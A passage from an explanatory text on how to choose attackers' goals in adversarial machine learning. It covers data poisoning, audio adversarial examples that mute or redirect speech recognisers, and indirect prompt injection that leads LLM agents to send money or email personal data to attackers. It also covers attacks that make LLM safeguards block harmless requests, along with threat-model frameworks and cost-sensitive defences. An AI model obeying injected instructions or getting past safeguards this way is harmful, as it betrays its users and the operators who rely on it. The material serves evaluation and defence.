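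Gains in other classes can further hide the loss. In the federated experiment, recall for dogs fell by 69.2 points, which alone would have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.9 points, so the other nine classes must have gained about 30 points of recall in total. Most of the gain was probably for cats, because a model that rarely outputs "dog" also mistakes fewer cats for dogs. In a milder version of the attack, dogs lost 6.1 points, cats gained 3.0, and the other eight classes together changed by 0.2. Overall accuracy therefore fell by about 0.3 points, less than the typical chance variation of 0.4 points in a test with 10,000 images.

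In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao (2020) describe an attacker who adds altered and mislabelled images to the data used to retrain a finished model. In one version, the attacker wants to ruin the model's accuracy on a "victim" class without affecting the other classes, which is source misclassification with the added condition of stealth. In the other, the attacker wants the model to give every input the label of a "supplanter" class, which is targeted misclassification. They call the first "error-specific" and the second "error-generic", the reverse of how Biggio and Roli use these terms.

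Zhao and Lao chose "truck" as the victim class in CIFAR-10 and poisoned half of the retraining images. For comparison, they tried simply changing the labels of all the poisoned images. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The last column is the average of their results for the ten classes.

| Attack | Trucks | Most affected other class | All ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for a victim class | 51.1 | 5.3 (deer) | 5.5 |
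| All poisoned labels changed | 18.4 | 32.7 (deer) | 14.9 |

One attack lowered accuracy on trucks almost three times as much as the other, but lowered overall accuracy only a little more than a third as much. If misread trucks cause accidents, a defender who ranks the two attacks by overall accuracy would worry about the wrong one. On ImageNet, the attack lowered accuracy on the victim class by 62 points. That drop alone would lower the average over 1,000 classes by 0.06 points, although Zhao and Lao found the other classes harder to protect there.

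The supplanter attack can't stay hidden in this way, because users would quickly notice the loss of accuracy. Retraining an ImageNet model on one poisoned image for 20 passes lowered its accuracy from 74.87 to 6.73 per cent and moved 85.6 per cent of images from other classes to the supplanter class. Few owners would retrain a model on a single image, but on CIFAR-10 the attack still produced error rates above 50 per cent when the poisoned images were mixed with clean ones. The attack is an availability violation as well as a targeted attack, because it leaves the model useless for nearly everything.

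Reporting recall for each class exposes label flipping and victim-class attacks, but not a backdoor. Ordinary test images don't carry the trigger, so the model may label them all correctly, including those from the source class.

### One chosen image

An attack on a source class has to work on images the attacker has never seen. Some attackers, like the company that wanted a spam filter to block a rival's bid, care about only one input. W(s) then becomes W(x), where x is that single input.

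Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked single photographs. They call the photograph to be misclassified the "target instance", using "target" in its older sense of victim, and the class it should be mistaken for the "base class". To have a particular photograph of a fish labelled as a dog, the attacker slightly changes a picture of a dog so that the network's internal features for it resemble those for the fish. A person still sees a dog and labels it correctly. After training on this picture as a dog, the network may also label the fish as a dog. The attack uses no trigger, and the attacker doesn't need to control the labels or alter the photograph of the fish.

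The researchers tried this on 1,099 test photographs of dogs and fish, each time adding one poisoned image to the training data. The network mislabelled the chosen photograph every time, and its overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5 per cent. The attack was easy because the victim retrained only the network's last layer, which had more adjustable weights than there were training images and could memorise them all. When the victim retrained every layer of a CIFAR-10 network, the attack needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded up to 60 per cent of the time.

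Later work removed some of the limits. The attacker in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) has no access to the victim's network and prepares the images using substitute networks trained on similar data. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first successful attacks of this kind on deep networks that the victim trains from scratch.

Even recall for each class is too coarse to show this attack. If a test set has 1,000 images per class, one more error changes recall by 0.1 percentage points, and the photograph the attacker is targeting probably isn't in the test set. SCAn flagged a class of dogs that contained 70 images poisoned in this way, but it works by finding a second group of images within a class, and one poisoned image is hardly a group.

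## Speech recognition and language models: goals when the output is text

A digit classifier has nine possible wrong answers for each image, and an ImageNet classifier has 999. A speech recogniser outputs text, so it has too many possible wrong answers to list. With only the 26 letters and the space, there are about 200 trillion strings of ten characters.

The set of winning outputs can still describe what the attacker wants, because it can be a rule for deciding whether a given text is a win rather than a list. Each recording has its own correct transcript, so the set depends on the recording x instead of a class, and W(s) becomes W(x), as it did for the single photograph of a fish.

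| Goal | Recordings | Winning transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | any | any with enough wrong words |
| Source misclassification | for example, those that mention one company | any with enough wrong words |
| Targeted | any | one chosen phrase |
| Source/target | one chosen recording | one chosen phrase |

### Counting wrong words

The usual measure of an untargeted attack on speech recognition is the word error rate,

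(S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words replaced, D the number left out, I the number added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because added words count as errors.

Equal word error rates can do very different amounts of harm. If a recogniser drops "not" from "do not pay the invoice", the error rate is 20 per cent, the same as if it writes "invoices" for "invoice". Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, consider untargeted errors in speech usually uninteresting, because an attacker gains little from a misspelled word. That is true of a single misspelling, but an attacker who wants to make a whole recording unsearchable doesn't need the transcript to contain any particular phrase.

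An untargeted attack on speech should also leave the recording intelligible to people. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), a different paper with the same main title, reports word error rates for five recognisers and for human listeners. The strongest version of its attack raised the error rate of DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, from 13 to 103 per cent, and that of listeners from 7 to 77 per cent. With the mildest version, the error rates were 35 per cent for DeepSpeech and 10 per cent for listeners. The mildest version comes closer to what an attacker would want, even though it looks much weaker if one measures only the recogniser's errors.

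### A chosen phrase

Before 2018, the best targeted attack on speech recognition could only produce transcriptions that sounded like the original phrase. Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker who knows a recogniser's parameters can make it output any phrase.

They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, the space and a blank. To turn a sequence of these characters into text, the program merges repeats and then removes the blanks, so "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". Many sequences lead to the same phrase, and the probability of a phrase t is the sum of their probabilities:

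Pr(t | x) = Σ Π pᵢ(πᵢ).

The sum runs over all sequences π that reduce to t, and pᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability of the sequence's character in frame i. The attacker looks for a sound δ to add to the recording x that minimises

‖δ‖² − c·log Pr(t | x + δ),

while keeping δ below a set loudness. The constant c sets how much weight the phrase has compared with the size of the change. After each success, the attacker lowers the loudness limit and searches again, until no solution turns up.

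Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each. They added sound to the recordings, and all 1,000 attempts produced the chosen transcript exactly. Each added sound works for one recording, so this is source/target misclassification. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room.

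They also tried other starting sounds and outputs. The last column gives the decibel figures as the ratio of the added sound's peak to the recording's peak.

| Original sound | Chosen output | Average loudness of the change | Relative peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | a random phrase | −31 dB | 3% |
| Speech | a random phrase, with a refined search | −38 dB | 1% |
| Speech | nothing | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |
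| Classical music | a phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
| Any clip | text at 50 characters per second, the maximum | −18 dB | 13% |

Silence was the easiest target. Each extra character in the chosen phrase required a change about 0.1 decibels louder, but longer original recordings were easier to attack. Carlini and Wagner suggest that a long recording already contains many of the required sounds, so the attacker can silence the rest instead of creating new ones.

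The refined search works reliably only if the recogniser picks the most probable character in each frame. When the recogniser compared several candidate texts, as many do, the transcript was often closer to the chosen phrase than to the original but didn't match it exactly. An inexact match fails as a targeted attack, though it may still cause many word errors.

As with the digits, the fast gradient sign method could cause errors but couldn't reliably produce a chosen output. The successful attack took about an hour of computing per recording. Its sounds stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone, so Carlini and Wagner considered the practical threat limited. The attack could produce sounds that survived MP3 compression, but they had to be about 15 decibels louder.

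### One sound that silences a recogniser

An attacker who has to prepare a new sound for every recording can't attack live speech. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, made a single sound of 0.64 seconds that an attacker can play before any speech. Whisper, a family of speech recognition models from OpenAI, writes a transcript piece by piece and stops when it outputs a special end marker. The attacker looks for the sound a that maximises

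Π P(the first output is the end marker | a, then xⱼ),

where the product runs over a set of training recordings xⱼ. If the end marker comes first, the transcript is empty.

Raina and colleagues made a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models and tested each one on recordings it had not been made for. Between 97.8 and 99.7 per cent of the transcripts were empty, while a random sound of the same length had no effect. This is the harder form of targeted misclassification described in the first section, where every input has to give the chosen output.

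The remaining recordings were unusually long. For the multilingual medium-sized model, they averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the others. The attack still cut their transcripts to an average of 25 words. If only empty transcripts count as successes, these cases are complete failures for the attacker, even though the user lost over 40 per cent of the text.

The sound also worked on other collections of English speech, where it left at least 92 per cent of transcripts empty. It worked less well when Raina and colleagues set Whisper to translate foreign speech into English. The smallest model still output nothing for at least 94 per cent of recordings, but the medium-sized model did so for 10 to 51 per cent, depending on the language.

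The attackers in the face-recognition lock and crooked administrator cases chose an output to pass as someone else, but an attacker who chooses an empty transcript has other goals. A sound that causes an empty transcript can deny service to a deaf viewer who relies on live captions. If a platform checks transcripts for hate speech, the same sound lets a speaker evade the check. Raina and colleagues also suggest a protective use, in which people mute their own recordings so that an eavesdropper can't transcribe them automatically. The chosen output is the same in all these cases, but the harm depends on who relies on the transcript.

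A muting sound made for one Whisper model is unlikely to work on another, although an attacker can train one sound against several known models. Running several different recognisers on each recording would therefore be a defence, but it multiplies the computation needed.

Later work made the attack quieter and extended it to other models. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested two small Whisper models and found that the attack still worked when the sound was about a quarter as strong or lasted only 0.4 seconds. They also tried a looser goal, in which the end marker may come a little later. In one test, this attack emptied only 22.5 per cent of transcripts, but it shortened transcripts by 44 per cent on average and raised the word error rate from about a third to two thirds. The search for an attack sound for that model hadn't finished, and most results come from a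 single run, so the figures are rough. A filter that removes high frequencies weakened the original muting attack, but Wong and Shen didn't test it against the looser one.

Larger models that accept both speech and written instructions are vulnerable too. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025), a 3.2-second sound made one such model, Granite-Speech, produce no output for 98.5 per cent of recordings. The attack also worked when the instructions asked the model to translate the speech into French or identify the speaker's gender.

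A single sound can also force a particular phrase. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) used one sound for each of three phrases, including "Unlock the door", and tested each sound on recordings from three collections. The average success rate ranged from 72.8 to 92.6 per cent, depending on the phrase, while random noise never succeeded. An attacker who uses such a sound to unlock a door has the same goal as the burglar, although the technique resembles muting.

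### Agents that read untrusted text

A language model can also run as an agent that chooses actions and uses tools such as an email account or a payment system. It receives the user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page and hope the agent follows them. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

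Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a benchmark for these attacks with 97 user tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking accounts. They paired the tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker, to get 629 test cases. After each run, a program checks the state of the accounts and the agent's answer. This gives two measures:

- The targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's chosen action.
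- The untargeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent doesn't solve the user's task correctly, or solves it with harmful side effects.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill in 100 test cases. Without an attack, it succeeds in 80. With hidden text in the bill, it pays correctly in 30 and sends money to the attacker in 3. The targeted rate is 3 per cent and the untargeted rate is 70 per cent. Someone worried only about theft might accept this agent, but a company that needs its bills paid would not. The attack didn't cause all 70 failures, because 20 cases would have failed without it.

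Now suppose the hidden text asks the agent to send the attacker money first and pay the bill afterwards, and the agent does both in 60 cases. A tester who checks only the bill would count these as successes for the user. By AgentDojo's definition they are failures, because the transfer is a harmful side effect. Under this definition, every targeted success is also an untargeted one, as with ordinary labels.

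A low targeted rate may simply reflect an agent too weak to complete the attacker's task, such as a bank transfer. In the 2024 tests, Command R+ carried out the attacker's action in 1 per cent of cases and failed the user's task in 75 per cent, but it failed the user's task just as often without an attack.

The results for GPT-4o, which failed 31 per cent of tasks without an attack or a defence, show that the choice of defence depends on the attacker's goal:

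| Defence | Attacker's action carried out | User's task failed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 49.9% |
| Repeat the user's instructions after each use of a tool | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| Choose the permitted tools before reading any documents | 7.5% | 43.7% |
| Stop the agent if a detector finds an injection | about 8% | 78.9% |

The last two defences have almost equal targeted rates, but the detector often flagged ordinary text as an attack, and the agent stopped each time. An attacker who only wants the agent to fail may benefit from such a detector, because they can stop the agent with a crude injection that is sure to be caught. Repeating the instructions led to the fewest failed tasks, though Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that it would withstand an attacker who knows about it. Restricting the tools can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was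 true of 17 per cent of the cases.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried several texts meant only to make the agent stop, but none was better at stopping it than the injection that asked for a chosen action. Similarly, on ImageNet, searches aimed at chosen labels often found more errors than searches for any wrong label.

The difficulty also varied with the action the attacker chose. In the Slack tasks, where the attacker controlled much of the text that the agent read, 92 per cent of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded. In the travel tasks, the agent never completed one goal, which was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal data to the attacker. It often did one of the two, which would be enough for an attacker who wanted only the data if the agent sent the email.

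### Newer agents

In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because they were better at carrying out the attacker's instructions. GPT-5 doesn't fit this pattern. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used automated searches to find injections for 80 pairs, each made up of a user task and an attacker's goal. The best search had a targeted success rate of 45.2 per cent on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5. Injections prepared on the small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5.

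With four independent attempts, an attack on GPT-5 succeeded at least once for 30 per cent of the pairs. A single-attempt rate of 5 per cent could produce at most 20 per cent over four attempts, so the two figures must count attempts differently. Either way, an attacker who can send many emails is more likely to succeed than the single-attempt rate suggests.

The location of the hidden text can matter more than the choice of model. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's tasks on 13 models and put the same text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description. Gemini-3-Flash carried out the attacker's action in 8.8 per cent of cases with the text in the output and 74.6 per cent with it in the description. GPT-4.1 did so in 54.9 per cent of cases with the text in the output and 6.8 per cent with it in the description.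 Moving the text reversed which model was more vulnerable in 35 of the 78 possible pairs.

Large gaps like Gemini-3-Flash's were rare. A tester who checked only tool outputs would have underestimated the worse of the two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points, but by 29.4 points for GPT-5.4. As a defence, repeating the user's instructions helped much more against text in outputs than against text in descriptions. A filter that used the descriptions worked against both.

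The main figures in both 2026 papers are targeted rates, which measure how often the agent did what the attacker wanted. A model with a rate of 5 per cent could still fail many of its users' tasks under attack, as GPT-4o did with the detector. Hofer and colleagues also distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the attacker is typically the user and wants content that the model is meant to refuse.

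### Harmless requests that a safeguard refuses

Many language-model services have a safeguard that labels each request safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe ones. Like a spam filter, it can make two kinds of error, letting a dangerous request through or blocking a safe one.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often an attacker can cause false alarms. Their main experiments assume that the attacker can tamper with the requests a victim's software sends. With full knowledge of Llama Guard 3, an open safeguard model, the attacker could make it block more than 97 per cent of harmless requests. Without full knowledge of the model, the highest rates were 86.6 per cent for Llama Guard 3, 52.7 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 15.5 per cent for GPT-4o.

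The later versions of Llama Guard were easier to attack than the first, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that developers had neglected false alarms. Two existing defences made the attack less successful, but the safeguard then caught fewer than 30 per cent of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10 per cent of harmless ones even without an attack.

For the victim, this is a denial of service through false positives, as when a poisoned spam filter blocks legitimate mail. It is easier to notice than many other attacks in this section because the user sees every refusal. Someone whose requests suddenly start to fail can inspect the software, as Zhang and colleagues advise, but a user whose agent pays a thief as well as the bill may see nothing wrong until the bank statement arrives. The harm can still be serious if, for example, a hospital depends on the service and nobody has time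 to look for the cause.

### When there is no single right answer

"Misclassification" implies that each input has a correct label. A clear recording has something close to one correct transcript, but a sentence can have several good translations, and a request for a travel plan can have thousands of good answers. Each input x in these cases has a set A(x) of acceptable outputs instead of a single correct label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output falls outside A(x), and a targeted attack succeeds if the output falls inside a set T that the attacker has chosen.

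When the output is a label, the set of acceptable outputs A(x) contains only the true class and the attacker's target set T contains only a wrong one, so they never overlap, but they can when the output is text. Debenedetti and colleagues mention a user who asks an agent for a hotel recommendation, where one hotel's listing contains an injection that makes the agent always choose it. If that hotel is one of five equally good options, the recommendation is acceptable and a tester couldn't find an error in any single reply, even though the attacker has succeeded.

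The attack becomes visible only over many replies. If 1,000 users ask, each hotel should receive about 200 recommendations. If the attacker's hotel receives 900, the injection has diverted about 700 recommendations from its competitors. To detect this, a tester has to compare how often the agent recommends each hotel with and without the injection.

When the output is a label, a defence that stops every untargeted attack also stops every targeted one. This no longer holds when the attacker's target can also be an acceptable output. An agent that always gives an acceptable recommendation may offer no protection against a dishonest hotel that wants to be recommended.

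The instructions also affect which answers are acceptable. *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes a later attack by Raina and Gales in which a short sound makes Whisper translate speech when it is set to transcribe. Even an excellent translation is wrong for a court that needs a record of the speaker's own words. The attacker has chosen a task instead of a phrase, so the outputs that count as success differ for each recording, much as each digit has its own target in an all-to-all backdoor.

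AgentDojo avoids much of this difficulty by checking results instead of wording. For example, a program can test whether money left an account. Debenedetti and colleagues used such programs instead of a language model judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. But no simple program can decide whether a summary of a news article has become slanted, so people or another model must judge it. Judges who disagree about what counts as slanted will report different success rates for the same attack.

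## Choosing the attacker's goal for a given system

Testers rarely have time to examine every wrong output equally closely, but they can prioritize by ranking the attacker's goals by severity. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) did this for Microsoft's security reviews, comparing each goal with a familiar attack on ordinary software.

| Goal | Comparable software attack | Severity |
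|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| Source/target | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| Untargeted ("random") | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |
| Confidence reduction | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |

An attacker who can choose the label controls the model, which is comparable to a remote elevation of privilege, where an attacker uses a network to gain rights that he shouldn't have. An attacker who can't choose the label only disrupts the model, as in a non-persistent denial of service, which makes a system unusable only while the attack lasts. Marshall and colleagues make the same distinction for poisoning, which they rate Critical if the attacker wants particular examples misclassified and Important if he wants to ruin the data in general.

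### The ratings applied to a watchlist

These ratings suit a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face. A thief who passes as the owner gains all the owner's rights, while an attacker who only causes errors locks the owner out for a while.

These severity ratings don't suit a watchlist camera. A wanted man who evades recognition is still free after the attack ends, and the camera keeps working for everyone else. If any output other than his own name will do, his goal counts as random misclassification and is rated Important. A man who makes the camera mistake him for a particular fugitive carries out an attack rated Critical, even though its main effect is to get him stopped by the police.

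A defender of the ratings could count "no match" as an output. The wanted man then needs one specific wrong answer, which makes his attack source/target misclassification and therefore Critical. That severity is sensible, but the rating for the same man in the same glasses has risen a level only because the tester described the outputs differently.

False positives cause similar trouble. Marshall and colleagues give legitimate email marked as spam as an example of source/target misclassification, which is rated Critical. They put a flood of false alerts meant to overwhelm a monitoring team under confidence reduction, which is rated only Important. A companion guide to sorting reported bugs, also by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), describes coloured light on a stop sign that keeps a car from recognising the sign, so the car drives on. Any label that doesn't make the car stop would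 have the same effect, and a collision is more serious than a temporary outage.

The 2019 guidance also contains review questions, which are more useful here than its ratings because the answers depend on the system. They cover which of a product's actions could harm customers, how an attacker could get legitimate users refused, and what a false positive and a false negative would each lead to.

Microsoft's newer advice, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, also starts with consequences. It tells designers to decide what they need to protect before asking who the adversary is and what he wants. However, Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* still recommends the older guidance for generative AI applications that handle sensitive data.

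### What NIST, MITRE and the EU name

NIST (2025) classifies untargeted errors differently from Microsoft. Its taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025, divides attackers' objectives into availability, integrity and privacy, and puts all evasion attacks under integrity, so the wanted man and the thief with the phone are in the same category. The taxonomy distinguishes targeted from untargeted attacks only when it describes how attackers search for adversarial examples, and neither definition mentions the source class. Its general description of evasion covers only changing the label to one the attacker chooses, which leaves out the untargeted attacks it defines a page later.

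MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The catalogue has no separate entries for targeted and untargeted attacks. MITRE's *Craft Adversarial Data* covers altered inputs in general, with effects that range from misclassification and missed detections to high energy use. Other entries describe what an attacker does with such inputs:

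- MITRE's *Evade AI Model* includes hiding malware from a detector and using a deepfake to get past a biometric check, so it covers both avoiding detection and posing as someone else.
- MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* describes errors that gradually destroy an organisation's confidence in its system, until staff waste time repairing it and doing its work by hand. Despite the name, this is a loss of availability.
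- MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* covers false detections that waste analysts' time. It also covers AI agents that an attacker floods with minor actions needing human approval.

For poisoning, MITRE's *Poison AI Model* distinguishes a change limited to chosen categories from a general loss of performance. Entries like this help a tester think of attackers whom a list of label goals might miss, but they don't show which wrong labels would benefit each attacker.

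EU law leaves the choice of attacker's goal to the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". "Mistake" covers any wrong label, targeted or not. The same paragraph requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance". This is broad enough to include a dishonest hotel that gets an agent to recommend it, even if the recommendation is acceptable. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so the provider has to work out which mistakes are dangerous. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the article does not require attack success rates by class.

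Article 15 does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment, European Union Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products already subject to safety rules, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that buys a watchlist system in 2027 and leaves it unchanged therefore has until August 2030.

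### From labels to actions

Since none of these documents tells a tester which errors to look for, the tester has to start from what the system does with its answers. Take an invented baggage scanner that labels the main object in each bag as a gun, a knife, scissors, a laptop, an umbrella or a hairbrush. The tester can choose the goals in seven steps:

1. List every output and the action it triggers. "Gun" closes the lane and brings the police, "knife" and "scissors" lead to a search, and the other three labels let the bag through. The list should also include what happens when the scanner is unsure or finds nothing.
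2. Group the labels by action. The six labels form 30 pairs of source and target, but the three actions form only six.
3. Ask who gains from each wrong action. A smuggler wants his gun to go through, while someone with a grudge against the airport wants harmless bags to close lanes.
4. Assign a cost to each pair of true contents and wrong action.
5. Choose the pairs to defend, and set the highest success rate that is tolerable for each.
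6. State what the attacker knows and what he can change.
7. Attack each chosen pair and report the results separately.

The third step should include people who gain no money from an attack. Marshall and colleagues mention trolls who misuse certain words until an AI system bans those words, which shuts out legitimate users whose names match one of them. A tester who thought only of thieves and smugglers would miss this attack.

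The costs for the fourth step might look like this, with an unnecessary search as the unit:

| Main object | Lane closes | Officer searches the bag | Bag goes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 0 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Knife or scissors | 50 | 0 | 200 |
| Harmless object | 50 | 1 | 0 |

Mistaking a gun for a knife does little harm because an officer still opens the bag, though without police nearby. Mistaking a gun for an umbrella is 200 times as harmful. An untargeted test would count each error as one success. It also ignores which wrong driving action a misread stop sign causes.

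Grouping also changes how the tester should search for attacks. The smuggler needs any label in the group G that lets bags through, so a search aimed only at "umbrella" is too narrow and one aimed at any wrong label may stop at "knife". If z_i is the scanner's score for label i, a suitable search tries to raise

(highest z_i inside G) − (highest z_i outside G).

The attack succeeds when this difference is above zero. As on ImageNet, trying each label in G separately may find attacks that the combined search misses.

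### What the attacker knows and can do

The attacker's goal is only one part of a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also requires the attacker's knowledge and capabilities, because without all three nobody can tell which experiment would refute a claim of security. For example, "Our scanner resists attack" is too vague to refute. A claim that an experiment could refute is that a smuggler who knows the network's parameters and may add up to three ordinary objects to a bag gets a gun through less than 1 per cent of the time.

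The capabilities in a threat model have to match what the attacker can do. A smuggler can rearrange a bag, wrap the gun in foil or put a laptop on top of it, but he can't edit the scanner's image, so a limit on the change to each pixel would describe his abilities poorly. An employee with access to the scanner's computer might be able to edit the image, so the airport needs a second threat model for him.

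The guide recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a long-established rule in cryptography called Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers newly drawn for each bag meet both conditions, but a fixed random pattern added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find the pattern by comparing actual outputs with expected ones and then subtract it.

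Limiting queries protects a system less than it seems to. Marshall and colleagues suggest a minimum time between queries, which slows an attacker who needs many attempts to get a chosen label. But they add that the attacker may run all his experiments on another model, where the defender never sees them.

### One scanner with fewer errors and one with fewer missed weapons

Comparing two models for a simplified scanner, with only the labels "weapon" and "harmless", shows how much it matters to report results for each source/target pair. One in ten test bags holds a weapon, and the tester attacks every bag.

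| Successful attacks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bags flagged as weapons | 70% | 40% |
| Weapons passed as harmless | 5% | 30% |
| All bags, any wrong label | 63.5% | 39% |

The last row is a weighted average: 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 5 = 63.5 for model A, and 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 30 = 39 for model B. B is clearly better by the untargeted success rate, but a smuggler is six times as likely to get a weapon past B as past A.

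The untargeted rate also depends on which bags the tester collected. If 60 per cent of them had held weapons, the same two models would have scored 31 and 34 per cent, and A would have ranked first. The ranking changes when weapons make up about 55 per cent of the test bags. The share of weapons in the test set doesn't measure how often smugglers or vandals will attack the real scanner.

The choice between A and B depends on how much worse a missed weapon is than a false alarm. If it is c times as bad, the average harm from an attack in the original test, measured in false alarms, is 0.63 + 0.005c for A and 0.36 + 0.03c for B. The two are equal when c = 10.8. An airport that considers a missed weapon 1,000 times as bad should prefer A, since the average harm is 5.63 for A and 30.36 for B. An airport that uses the scanner to find forbidden bottles of water should prefer B, because a miss is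 then hardly worse than a needless search.

An average cost can still hide an unacceptable risk. Microsoft warns against multiplying impact by likelihood when ranking the risks of systems used on a very large scale, since a one-in-a-million event may occur thousands of times a day. It recommends ranking risks by impact alone and using likelihood to decide what kind of response to make. For the scanner, this is a reason to set a limit on missed weapons before comparing averages. With a limit of 2 per cent, the airport would reject both models.

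Reporting by pair requires enough examples of each source. If the test set contains only 20 weapons, model A's 5 per cent is a single bag. Even 30 attempts without a success would be weak evidence that an attack doesn't work, because an attack that works 10 per cent of the time fails 30 times in a row about 4 per cent of the time. The tester may need to collect far more bags with guns than would pass through an airport.

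An evaluation that runs several attacks on the same source/target pair should combine their results for each bag. Suppose one attack hides 20 of 100 guns and a second hides 20 different ones. Each has a success rate of 20 per cent, but a smuggler who can use either attack can hide 40. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends combining results for each example, partly because this prevents unfair comparisons in which one defence looks better under one attack and another looks better under a second.

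The tester also has to report errors on bags that nobody has tampered with, because a useless scanner that flags every bag would still catch every smuggled weapon.

### Training a model to resist the costly errors

A table of costs can guide training as well as testing. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Zhang and Evans use a cost matrix C, whose entry for classes j and k is the harm done when an attacker alters an input of class j so that the model labels it k. Errors with zero cost don't count. For each class j, the labels with a cost above zero form a set Ω_j, which plays the same role as the set of winning outputs, W(s).

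The method relies on certified robustness, meaning a mathematical proof that no attack within a given budget can succeed on a particular input. For an input of class j and a costly label k, it computes a lower bound on

(score of j) − (score of k)

over every change the budget allows. If the bound is at least zero for every k in Ω_j, no such change can put a costly label ahead of the correct one. The input may still be vulnerable to harmless mistakes. A picture of a gun can pass this test even if an attacker could get the scanner to label it "knife", provided that this error has a cost of zero.

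Zhang and Evans measure the result in two ways, both limited to inputs from classes where a costly error is possible. The cost-sensitive robust error is the share of these inputs without such a proof. The robust cost is the total cost of the errors that the proof can't rule out, divided by the total number of these inputs.

The two measures may rank models differently. Suppose a test contains 100 guns and 100 knives, and a missed gun costs 10 while a missed knife costs 4. The first model lacks a proof for 5 guns and 20 knives, which gives an error of 12.5 per cent and a cost of (50 + 80)/200 = 0.65. The second model lacks a proof for 15 guns and 5 knives, which gives a lower error of 10 per cent but a higher cost of (150 + 20)/200 = 0.85. Both measures are pessimistic, because a missing proof doesn't mean that an attack exists.

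The training objective combines the ordinary classification loss, which keeps the model accurate on unaltered inputs, with a penalty that grows as the lower bounds for costly pairs fall. The penalty gives more weight to pairs that cost more. In experiments with small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, this substantially reduced the cost-sensitive robust error while largely preserving ordinary accuracy, though both datasets are far simpler than X-ray images of luggage. Zhang and Evans also found that standard cost-sensitive classifiers, which are trained to avoid costly errors on ordinary inputs, were ineffective against adversarial examples.

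*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) combines a cost matrix with a different kind of proof. In randomized smoothing, the model labels many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and the most common label wins. A small change to the input can shift the votes only so far. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the correct label y wins a share p_y of the votes and label k wins p_k, then k can't overtake y unless the change has a straight-line length of at least

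(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_k)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

Here too, ignoring harmless errors makes it possible to guarantee robustness to larger changes. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model labels noisy copies of one X-ray image "gun" 70 per cent of the time, "knife" 25 per cent and "umbrella" 5 per cent. A guarantee against every wrong label is limited by "knife", the most likely wrong label, and covers changes up to a length of 0.30. A guarantee against "umbrella" alone covers changes up to 0.54. The model is the same in both cases, so part of the improvement in cost-sensitive robustness comes from ruling out fewer errors. In practice, the shares are estimates from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

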